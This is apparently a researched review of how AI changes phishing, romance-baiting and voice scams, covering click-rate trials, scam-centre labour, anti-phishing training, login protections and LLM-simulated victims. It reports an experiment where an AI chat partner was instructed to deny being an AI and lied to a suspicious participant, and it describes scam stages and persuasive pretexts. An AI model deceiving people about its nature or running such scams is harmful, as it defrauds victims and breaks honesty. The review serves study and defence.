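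The pretext had a much larger effect on clicks than whether a human or GPT-4 wrote the message. About 21% of people clicked when the message seemed to come from their supervisor, compared with under 5% for the job offer, regardless of who wrote it. An attacker with access to a supervisor's account would therefore gain far more from using it than from replacing a good human writer with GPT-4. Among IT and information security staff, 13% clicked, slightly above the average for all employees.

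The 2024 test at three Central European companies used 36,699 emails, not counting those with QR codes. One email, written with the free version of ChatGPT from public information about each company, invited employees to take a staff survey. Another, which the researchers designed, told them their account was locked. Czybik and colleagues cite click rates of over 30% from this test, but these are percentages of the people who opened the email, not of everyone who received it.

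At a financial firm with about 1,500 employees, the ChatGPT survey drew clicks from 21% of recipients and the locked-account email from 2%. At a manufacturer with more than 30,000 employees, the survey drew clicks from 3% and the locked-account email from 5%. The third company received only 39 of these emails. The researchers did not test the difference statistically because the pretexts were so different. They suggest that staff at the financial firm already used the login check that the locked-account email asked them to set up, and that a single survey topic may not have appealed to the manufacturer's varied workforce.

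## Scams carried out through conversation and voice

Most of the experiments so far measured how people responded to a single message, but some frauds depend much more on what happens after the recipient replies. In romance baiting, a scammer poses as a possible partner or friend, builds trust over weeks or months, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a victim who at first refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and instead asked for help managing his own account. An experiment with a single email would have recorded that refusal as a failed attack.

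In a long conversation, the scammer can ask again as long as the recipient keeps replying. Suppose that each day the recipient has a chance *a* of agreeing to a request and a chance *d* of breaking off contact. If both chances stay constant and the scammer never gives up, the share of recipients who eventually agree is

a / (a + d)

With a = 2% and d = 8%, one in five targets agrees. If the scammer becomes more pleasant to talk to and d falls to 4%, one in three agrees, even though each request is no more persuasive than before.

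Researchers have mostly studied email. Of the 56 studies in the survey by Chen and colleagues, six deal with conversational phishing and three with voice. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* that most work on detecting fraudulent texts classifies each message separately, which can miss an attacker who builds trust before asking for anything.

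Gressel and colleagues found this problem when they tested three content filters on AI-generated conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and all of those flags were for harmless messages. The romance-baiting conversations ended before anyone asked for money, so they contained little for a filter to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the text of a phishing email can look innocent, and their point applies even more strongly to these conversations.

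### Inside the scam operations

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the interviews may not represent the whole industry.

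The researchers divide the scam into three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then build trust with the rest, following scripts and playbooks. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who extracts the money.

According to the paper, 87% of scam labour goes into the first two stages. That figure is based on a staffing count from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so the share elsewhere could be quite different. But 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between workers, which suggests that dividing the labour is common. This division of labour also means that an AI system could take over the chatting without having to handle the money.

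### A week with two chat partners

To find out whether AI could build trust, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and related networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

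The agent had instructions to deny being an AI. One participant became suspicious because the replies were so caring, and asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. The agent claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

After the week, 22 participants rated how much they trusted each partner. The p-values below give the chance of a gap in trust at least as large as the one observed if people trusted both partners equally.

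| Measure | Higher average | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | AI | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | AI | 0.020 |
| Reliability | AI | 0.076 |
| Trust in an online setting | AI | 0.085 |
| Overall trust score | AI | 0.007 |

The evidence is strongest for emotional trust, which included whether participants felt they could confide in the partner. It is weaker for reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise. A scammer needs some of both, because victims have to believe they will get their money back.

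On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

### What 22 participants can establish

Those percentages correspond to about ten people for the AI and about four for the human partners. The 95% intervals are 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partners.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but because the same people received both requests, whether it is depends on how many agreed to only one. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

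Another ten people joined the main study but withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. Counting them as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 12.5% without changing the ratio between them. The lower rates may be more realistic, because a scammer also fails when a target loses interest after three days.

Two features of the study design probably raised compliance with both partners. Participants had to chat every day, which removed most of the chance that they would break off contact (the *d* in the formula above). The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, and people may follow a suggestion from a university researcher that they would ignore from a stranger.

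The human benchmark was weak. The employees chatted as part of their normal duties, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that their human partners probably did worse than a real operation would. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, so its advantage may have come partly from being available and attentive. That would still count as uplift for a criminal, because a worker with dozens of other conversations open cannot give each person the same attention.

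When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Perhaps a week of conversation also provides far more clues than one text message, but people don't use them until told to look. In Francia and colleagues' study of single text messages, people who knew to look still did no better than chance.

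### Automated calls and cloned voices

A phone call gives the recipient less time to think, and the caller can answer doubts immediately. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes the security firm Mandiant as saying that interactive attacks are also much harder for automated controls to stop.

The largest recent experiment on AI voices, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), measured what people said they would do. It surveyed 4,100 US adults, who each heard a recording of a call or read a transcript, and interviewed 12 more people. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of survey participants said they would or might comply. The rate reached 36% for a caller posing as a relative in distress. The best AI voices received similar ratings to human voices.

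The strongest predictor of compliance that the researchers measured was how persuasive participants found the caller. A donation request in a human voice had a compliance rate of 32.6%, so an emotional story may work well without any AI. A sample of 4,100 leaves little random error in the overall rate, but counting "might comply" as compliance is generous. Participants also could not question the caller, and the relative in the recording was not their own.

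*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which participants could reply to the caller. The 240 participants, recruited online, each played an employee of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. An automated system based on GPT-4 phoned them and tried to obtain that information. It succeeded with 52% of participants overall, 77% of those given no warning, and 33% of those given the strongest warning.

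All four groups spoke to an AI caller, so the experiment measures the effect of warnings rather than how much AI helps scammers. The secrets were also fictitious, and people may give away an invented company's password more readily than their own, especially if they think answering questions is part of the role.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested the cloned voice of someone the participant knew, which the other two experiments did not. It involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair allowed the researchers to clone their voice, and the other received a call in that voice that seemed to come from the person's number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, but seven pairs are too few to estimate how often such calls would succeed. The only immediate defence participants saw was agreeing on a family code word.

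### How these outcomes differ from clicks

People can click out of habit without trusting the sender, and they can refuse a request even from a chat partner they trust. More than half of the participants in Gressel and colleagues' study did not install the app that the AI recommended, despite the AI's high trust scores. A trust score is therefore better evidence of whether a relationship has formed than of how much money a scammer would get from it.

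Disclosure is closer to a loss, because some frauds need only a password or account number. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) counted the personal details that people gave to chatbots designed to elicit them. People gave truthful information to a chatbot with a reciprocal style and trusted it as much as a harmless one. They gave false details to some chatbots more often than to others, so a simple count can overstate an attack's success.

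Comparing the 46% compliance rate in the romance-baiting study directly with the 10.4% click rate in Braunschweig would make little sense. Complying with a harmless request is an action, like clicking, but the 46% is a share of people who had already chatted for a week. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 2% of the people a scammer contacts reply, and that a fifth of those are still talking a week later. A compliance rate of 46% would then amount to about 0.18% of everyone contacted, and a rate of 18% to about 0.07%.

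Researchers cannot ethically test how many of these people would go on to lose their savings, because taking real money or faking intimacy for months would harm participants. Gressel and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval to deceive people even though the conversations were platonic and lasted only a week. They also screened volunteers for distress, reviewed the chats twice a day, and explained the deception afterwards.

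*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) was even more cautious. It told participants that some of the voices were AI-generated and played only the opening of each scam, stopping before any request for information or action. This protected participants but limited the study to how people judge a voice.

As a compromise, researchers could give participants a small sum and see whether they hand it over, much as Akbulut and colleagues used small real stakes in their manipulation studies. People may be more careless with $10 from a researcher than with their own savings, but the decision would at least involve a loss.

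### When conversation needs fewer workers

A person can usually make only one phone call at a time, but scam workers already handle dozens of text chats at once. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that one man trafficked to a centre in Myanmar used AI-built software to chat with more than 100 people on a typical shift.

Whether AI saves scammers money depends on whose labour it replaces. Heiding and colleagues estimate that phone scams run by people lose money at US wages, while several AI voice systems would make a profit of only $1 to $3 an hour. Scam centres that use forced labour do not pay US wages, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to commercial models.

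In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a synthetic online environment and found that using mid-sized open models cut costs by more than 90% compared with human labour. The leading commercial models' safeguards held up, and very small models could not run the scam on their own. These findings concern cost and capability, and real recipients might respond differently.

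Cheaper conversation could also change who becomes a target. Continuing a conversation pays only if

chance of success × money obtained > cost of continuing

If a conversation costs a scammer $100 and a successful one brings in $5,000, the chance of success has to exceed 2% for the scammer to make a profit. If the cost falls to $10, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Scammers now drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. At the lower cost, they could afford to keep talking to many of these people. The average success rate per conversation might then fall even as the number of victims rose.

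The work left to people would limit how far such an operation could grow. In the division that Gressel and colleagues examined, about 39 of the 300 staff handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technical systems. If AI took over all the chatting and the remaining work grew in proportion to the number of victims, moving all 300 people into those jobs would let the division handle at most 7.7 times as many victims. The real limit would probably be lower, because operations give the final stage to their most skilled staff.

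People also set up the accounts and sometimes appear on camera. iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), a report on Anthropic's findings, describes operations in which AI runs the chats and a person steps in briefly to make the persona seem real.

Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep control of the final stage, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Insiders gave that reason when models were much less capable than they are now, so it may no longer apply to persuading the victim to pay. Laundering the proceeds is different because it also depends on getting money through banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that may block it.

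## What happens after the click, and what training changes

A bank may still block a transfer after a scammer has talked someone into making it. Employers can similarly limit the damage after an employee clicks a phishing link, and many also train staff in the hope of preventing the click.

### Eight months of tests at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at a large healthcare organisation in California. Between January and October 2023, the organisation's security staff sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. They used ten different emails, or lures, and counted clicking the link as a failure.

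The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either a static list of tips or an interactive exercise. Each type came in a generic version and a version adapted to the email the person had just fallen for.

The control group's click rate was about 14%, and the trained groups' average was 1.7 percentage points lower. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of lure mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

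Only people who clicked saw the training, about 10% of recipients in a typical test. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, which could be much smaller than the effect of studying the material.

In the interactive groups, employees who had completed an exercise had 19% lower odds of a later click than those who had not. Employees chose whether to finish, so those who did may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. But employees completed only 16% of the generic interactive sessions, compared with 33% of the generic static ones, so those who finished the interactive exercise may have been unusually careful.

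All employees also had to take a separate security course every year. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before.

In Braunschweig, AI personalisation raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points compared with the controls. The two workplaces and their emails differed, but training like San Diego's would probably not offset an increase that large.

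### Evidence for and against training

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that training could even backfire. They studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half were directed to a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, which might have lowered their guard. (Only 151 people completed the questionnaire.)

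In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory training at a US financial technology firm. Afterwards, 10.5% of the 12,049 trained employees clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 9.8% of an untrained control group. The control group had only 462 members, so the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 more. The results therefore do not rule out a benefit as large as the one found in San Diego.

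A more encouraging result from the same study is that training appeared to help more against the hardest lures than against easy ones, by more than nine percentage points. That would matter for AI-written phishing, which is likely to include more hard lures. But only about 170 members of the control group would have received a hard email, so the finding needs a larger test.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. Across more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails at 20 organisations, susceptibility fell by about half within six to eight months. However, this is a trend over time rather than a comparison with untrained staff. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the vacation email in the first month and the Outlook email in the last, its click rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

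The design of the training page may also matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. They estimated that clicking on one test email and seeing the training page made someone 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. This increase almost disappeared when the page combined an appeal to emotions or rules of thumb with a clear request to report phishing. However, each page accompanied only one email, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

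Proofpoint, whose platform UC San Diego Health used, called the trial's results predictable given research on learning. Two of the four training pages came directly from Proofpoint's library.

AI could make training more personal, but the evidence so far is slight. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 51 students in which those who used an AI coach averaged 93% on a quiz, compared with 85% for users of a commercial course and 82% for students with no training. The quiz came straight after the training and tested knowledge, not how students would handle an email weeks later.

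Warnings on suspicious emails had a much larger effect in Lain and colleagues' study, cutting clicks by about two-thirds. But the company put them only on its simulated phishing emails, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings would probably work less well if they also appeared on legitimate emails.

### Rating the difficulty of a lure

A NIST slide lists ten click rates, ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%. Without knowing how hard each email was to recognise as phishing, an employer cannot tell whether a low rate reflects careful staff or an easy test.

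NIST developed its Phish Scale to provide that context. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, describe how to rate an email in two parts:

1. The rater counts the cues in the email. The guide lists 23 kinds in five categories: errors, technical indicators such as a misleading link, visual presentation, language and content, and common tactics such as a limited-time offer. Each instance counts, so five spelling and grammar mistakes add five to the total.
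2. The rater scores premise alignment, which is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work, their organisation and current events. An unpaid invoice fits an accounts department better than a laboratory.

Fewer cues and a better fit make an email harder to recognise. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* gives the resulting ratings.

| Cues | Good fit | Medium fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
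| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Rozema and Davis found that click rates rose with the difficulty rating, from 7.0% for easy lures to 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. This supports using the scale to compare groups of emails, though two emails with the same rating can have quite different click rates.

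The scale also counts posing as a supervisor as a cue, and it treats emails with more cues as easier to detect. Yet in Bethany and colleagues' experiment, the email from a supervisor drew far more clicks than the other two. A good fit can offset the extra cue in the rating, but a simple count of cues treats a reason to trust the email the same as a spelling mistake.

A language model can remove spelling mistakes and generic greetings from a phishing email, and can tailor the email to the recipient if it has information about them, but it cannot make a false web address genuine. To isolate the effect of better writing, researchers could compare emails with the same premise and technical details but different wording. Matching the emails on overall difficulty would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

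### Clicks, passwords and reports

Difficulty also affects how to read Pistachio's analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which Townsend (2026) covered for SecurityWeek in September in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*. Pistachio sells phishing simulations and staff training. According to its report, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the findings cover 123,692 people at the 648 client organisations with a complete 12-month record.

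Pistachio argues that employers should count reports and leaked credentials as well as clicks. It found that 1.57% of people gave away their credentials on their first test. Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) shows that clicks peaked at around six months, when the tests were hardest. By 12 months, people reported suspicious emails nearly twice as often as they clicked on them.

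Pistachio presents its results as growing resilience, but it describes no untrained comparison group. Clients who stayed for a full year may also have taken security more seriously than those who left. The company recommends tests that adapt to each person, and it sells such tests. Because the three outcomes can change independently, its case for counting all of them is stronger than its evidence that training improved them.

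A click rate does not show how many people report a phishing email or enter their credentials. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 12.5% of test emails led to a click and 5.6% to a report. In the campaigns that measured credential entry, 3.0% of emails led to it. Lain and colleagues found that 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action, such as submitting credentials or enabling macros in an attachment. That share is too high, because the company could not detect people who opened an attachment and went no further. There is no standard rate for converting clicks into stolen passwords.

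### Which protections depend on judgement

Even after stealing a password, an attacker must get past other protections to cause a loss. Better-written phishing can do more to weaken the protections that rely more on the recipient.

| Protection | Does it depend on the recipient's judgement? | Can better-written text weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to enter a password | Yes | Yes |
| Password manager that checks the web address | Only if the person overrides it | Somewhat |
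| Login code or approval request | Partly | Yes |
| Passkey or hardware security key | No, for the login itself | No |
| Payment check | Partly, unless software enforces it | Yes, if staff can skip it |
| Early reporting | Yes, but one alert colleague may be enough | Yes |

A password manager can detect that a copied login page has the wrong web address and leave the password field blank, however the page is worded. But a persuasive message might still lead someone to copy the password in by hand.

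Many second login checks still leave a decision to the employee. Someone who believes a message is from the IT department may type a code into a fake page or read it out over the phone. KnowBe4, another training company, lists "MFA bombing" among the methods of the criminal group Scattered Spider. In MFA bombing, attackers send repeated login requests, hoping the employee will approve one. A message explaining the requests could make approval more likely.

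A passkey is a cryptographic key that a device uses only with the website it was created for. It does not work on a copied page at another address, and the employee has no code to give away. Hardware security keys can work the same way. Attackers may still get in if the organisation allows a password as a fallback or if they persuade the help desk to reset an account, and neither kind of key stops malware. Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware-based login checks and password managers may be a better investment than training, though both can be difficult to use.

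Payment checks protect money even when an attacker has taken over a colleague's mailbox. A clerk can call a supplier on a number already on file before changing the supplier's bank details. This also helps when an incoming call uses a cloned voice. A convincing message may persuade the clerk that there is no time to call. Payment software that requires a second person's approval is harder to bypass this way, but that person might believe the same message.

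Some money can be recovered even after payment. The law firm Alston & Bird describes an FBI team that froze hundreds of millions of dollars in fraudulent transfers in 2025. A freeze can work no matter how convincing the original email was, but only if someone notices the fraud before the money is moved again.

### One report can protect many people

Reporting differs from the other protections because one person's report can help others who would have been deceived. In Lain and colleagues' study, about 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. They estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, probably including one within five minutes.

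Employees were right in 68% of their reports. An automated system checked the reports first, which left the IT department only about one and a half emails a day to handle. During the last five months, the reports could have exposed 252 real campaigns soon after they started.

A report can still come too late for the first victim. At Rozema and Davis's firm, 17 lures drew both reports and clicks, and the first report came before the first click for only nine of them.

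Reporting also offers less protection against targeted attacks. At the 5.6% reporting rate in Hydari and colleagues' data, and assuming people decide independently, at least one of 100 recipients would almost certainly report an email, but the chance falls to 44% with ten recipients. In *Engineered Persuasion*, the most detailed emails produced fewer reports. If AI makes every email in a campaign different, then after one is reported, the IT department has to find the others by their sender or link instead of their wording.

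### Losses can change without the click rate

Suppose AI doubles the number of clicks at a firm where every account requires a passkey. Attackers who only want passwords collect more of them but still cannot log in, so losses stay the same. *Ask a security trainer* (2026), from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, similarly says that AI makes phishing more effective but that the defences remain largely the same.

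Losses can also rise without any clicks. In business email compromise, an attacker poses as an executive or supplier, often to request a payment. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) describes an FBI warning that AI can quickly write such emails, which may contain a link or just tell the recipient to wire money. KnowBe4 found that a phone number was the only means of attack in 5.5% of phishing emails. A test that records only clicks would count recipients as safe even if they called the number or wired the money.

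The number of incidents can be a poor guide to the money lost. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than for any other category. Yet phishing and spoofing are not among the ten costliest crime types listed by the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, while business email compromise ranks second with $3 billion in losses. These categories can hide phishing's contribution, because a fraud that began with a password stolen through phishing may be counted as business email compromise.

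PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports $30.3 million in AI-linked business email compromise losses, about 1% of all losses from that type of fraud. The FBI counted only cases in which the victim mentioned AI, so the true share is probably higher.

Payment requests are harder to test than links. Lain and colleagues' partner company planned a ninth simulated email, from a sender posing as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff. A safer test could use a fictitious supplier in a payment system that cannot release money, and record whether staff call to check the request before approving it.

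## Language models in the recipient's place

Testing phishing on people takes time and can upset them, and researchers cannot ethically run some scams to the end. Some studies therefore use a simulated recipient, a language model told to respond to a message as a person would. The model can process thousands of messages in an afternoon without putting anyone's savings at risk, but its responses are useful only if they predict what people would do. A model can also be the actual recipient, because people now let AI agents read their email and act on it. The agent's own mistakes can then cause losses.

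### Meta's simulated victim

In 2024, Meta tested its Llama 3 models on spear phishing as part of a wider set of security tests, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). One model invented a victim's profile, including an occupation and interests, and another played that victim in a conversation. The model under test tried to talk the victim into something unsafe, such as installing malware. A judge model graded 250 of these conversations for each model tested.

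Human graders rated persuasiveness on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports success rates, as judged by a model, of 24% for Llama 3 70B and 14% for the much larger 405B. Each was tested on 250 cases, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But only a test on people could show whether the smaller model was better at phishing people or just better at persuading this simulated victim.

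The judge model's scores correlated strongly (r = 0.89) with those of four human graders, who each rated ten conversations per model. One of the five models was very weak, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. More importantly, the graders rated the attacker's persuasion skills, so their agreement with the judge model is not evidence that the simulated victim behaved like a real one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have, and that well-designed studies with human participants would be more accurate.

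### What a trial of attackers requires

The same paper reports a trial with human attackers, though it tested hacking rather than phishing. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B.

Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because results varied so much between participants, the trial could have detected only a large effect and does not rule out a moderate uplift for novices.

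The order of the two stages was a bigger problem. Everyone worked without the model first, so improvement from practice could have been mistaken for uplift. Some participants had less time in the second stage because it overlapped with their meetings, which could have hidden uplift. Randomly choosing who starts with the model would balance out the effect of practice, but people who start with it may carry what they learn into the unaided task. Separate, randomly assigned groups avoid this, although they require more participants.

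Both groups should have the same amount of time and the same ordinary tools. The unaided group should have no chatbot, and the AI group needs time to learn its tool. Researchers should report results for beginners and professionals separately.

A computer can tell whether someone has solved a hacking challenge, but a phishing trial also needs recipients. The researchers would have to send out the participants' messages, at random and without telling recipients which group wrote them. They also need many writers. Suppose that 30 people write an email with AI, 30 write one without, and each email goes to 50 recipients. That makes 1,500 recipients per group, but people who get the same email tend to respond alike. The usual correction divides the sample size by

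1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of recipients per email and ρ measures how alike their responses are. If ρ is 0.05, the 1,500 recipients provide only as much information as about 435 who each got a different email. Even with unlimited recipients, 30 emails could never be worth more than 600. The human benchmark in the experiment on 101 university volunteers, a single email, is the extreme case.

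### Scoring simulated people against real ones

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with published research on people. Its benchmark, SP-ABCBench, consists of 30 tests drawn from 15 human studies. Four tests cover attitudes, 11 cover behaviour, and 15 cover relationships between variables, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk in sharing their data. The researchers gave each model personas that matched the original participants in age, sex, education and income as closely as the published information allowed.

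The twelve models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 50.4, ten points behind its smaller version, GPT-4.1-Mini. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason did not help. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too rational to imitate people who decide in a hurry. Current models are more capable than any of the twelve, but these results give no reason to assume they imitate people better.

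The behaviour tests cover choices such as whether to give a real name on a sign-up page, or whether to swap an anonymous gift card for a more valuable one that the issuer can trace. None of the tests is about clicking on phishing links.

One of them is based on a study in which people revealed more about themselves on a casual-looking web page than on a professional-looking one. If 70% of simulated people answer honestly on the casual page and 50% on the professional one, the ratio r is 1.4. The score is then

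- 50r, if r is 1 or less
- 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), if r is above 1, with r capped at 100

| Ratio in the simulation | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (effect in the wrong direction) | 40 |
| 1 (no effect) | 50 |
| 1.4 | 54 |
| 1.8 | 56 |
| 10 | 75 |
| 63 | 95 |

This formula uses the human result only to determine which direction counts as correct. According to the paper's appendix, a ratio closer to the published one indicates better alignment for some tests, but the formula as printed gives larger effects higher scores. A simulation that exactly reproduced the 1.8-fold effect of personalisation in Braunschweig would score 56, while one that exaggerated it to 63-fold would score 95.

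The median score on behaviour tests was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, so in a typical test the simulated people barely reacted to the change that had affected real people. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests when the prompt told agents to weigh loss of privacy against benefits and to decide as imperfectly as people do. On average, such prompts raised behaviour scores by only about three points. Under the formula, a behaviour score above 95 would require at least a 63-fold effect, which few experiments on people produce. The only score above 95 that the paper identifies, 96.71, came from a relationship test.

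Small changes in the persona could also reverse a result. On the test with the two web pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 when its personas contained only demographic facts, so the simulated people were about 11 times as open on the casual page as on the professional one. When the personas also described traits relevant to the test, the score fell to 1. The simulated people distrusted the casual page and were about 2% as open there as on the professional one.

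### Too uniform and too responsive

Simulated people also tend to be too much alike. SP-ABCBench includes a survey question about how often people shred or burn personal documents. With one type of persona, 754 of 759 simulated respondents chose the highest answer. With a less specific type, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. If simulated employees were as uniform as the first group, almost all or almost none of them would click on a phishing email.

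In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated offices with real email archives, including messages among 149 people at Enron. The agents gradually stopped starting new conversations. When the researchers added some real messages to keep the simulation active, the agents wrote too much. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too responsive. They got more realistic traffic by using a statistical model of past email to decide when each agent could act. Most simulated recipients in phishing research have an even less realistic task, because they get one message and must consider it. Real employees leave many messages unopened and click on others without reading them properly.

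Long scams are also difficult to simulate. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) criticises simulations for assuming that a model plays its part equally well from the first turn to the last. It also cites interviews in which teachers found that simulated students used uniformly complex language and lacked emotional responsiveness. A simulated victim with the same faults would be a poor test of romance baiting.

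Checking simulated dialogues against human conversations helps only if the people in those conversations resemble the victims being simulated. Lochstampfor and Roy describe a set of 3,200 simulated phone scam dialogues that its creators validated against 179 hours of human scam-baiting. Scam-baiters pretend to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time, so a model that talks like them may not respond as a real victim would.

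Using a simulated recipient to improve attacks makes these errors more serious. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) had a model play a victim and rate its likelihood of clicking from 1 to 10, then used the ratings to decide which attack strategies to develop further. The strategies became more sophisticated, but this process selects whatever the model rates highly, so some of them may only exploit quirks of the model and not work on people. A rating of 8 also does not mean that 80% of people would click.

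### How to validate a simulated recipient

To validate a simulated phishing recipient, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the results of a field test that was not in the model's training data. That data may include the published results of earlier experiments, so it would be best to record the predictions before the field test starts.

| What to predict | Example from a field test on people |
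|---|---|
| Which lures draw the most clicks | At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy |
| How much a change to the email matters | In Braunschweig, personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 |
| Which groups click more | Over 30 days of unannounced emails, older adults were more susceptible than younger ones |

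A simulation that only ranks lures correctly could still help an employer choose emails for training, but correct rankings aren't enough to estimate uplift. Suppose real click rates are 6% without AI and 10% with it, and a simulation gives 30% and 50%. The simulation has the right ranking and ratio, but it gives a difference of 20 percentage points instead of four.

The simulation should also outperform simpler methods, or there is little reason to use it. Hydari and colleagues describe one such method, the Phishing Funnel Model of 2021, which uses ordinary machine learning to predict how far someone will go with a phishing website. NIST's Phish Scale would be another fair comparison.

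Training a simulation on people's actual decisions might work better than asking a model to play a personality. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) argues for this on the grounds that broad personality traits are not based on data about any particular person. One new source of data is *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026), a set of invented workplace emails. It includes 4,380 judgements by 30 people, who took 25.3% of the phishing emails for legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate ones for phishing. A good simulation should make both kinds of mistake about as often as these participants did. However, they had just completed a short training module, and they were labelling emails rather than deciding whether to click.

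*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues for using simulations only where researchers have established that they are valid. Li and colleagues are slightly more permissive. They think current simulations may be good enough to suggest what could go wrong, as long as experts judge the suggestions, but not to estimate rates or effect sizes.

### An agent with access to the inbox

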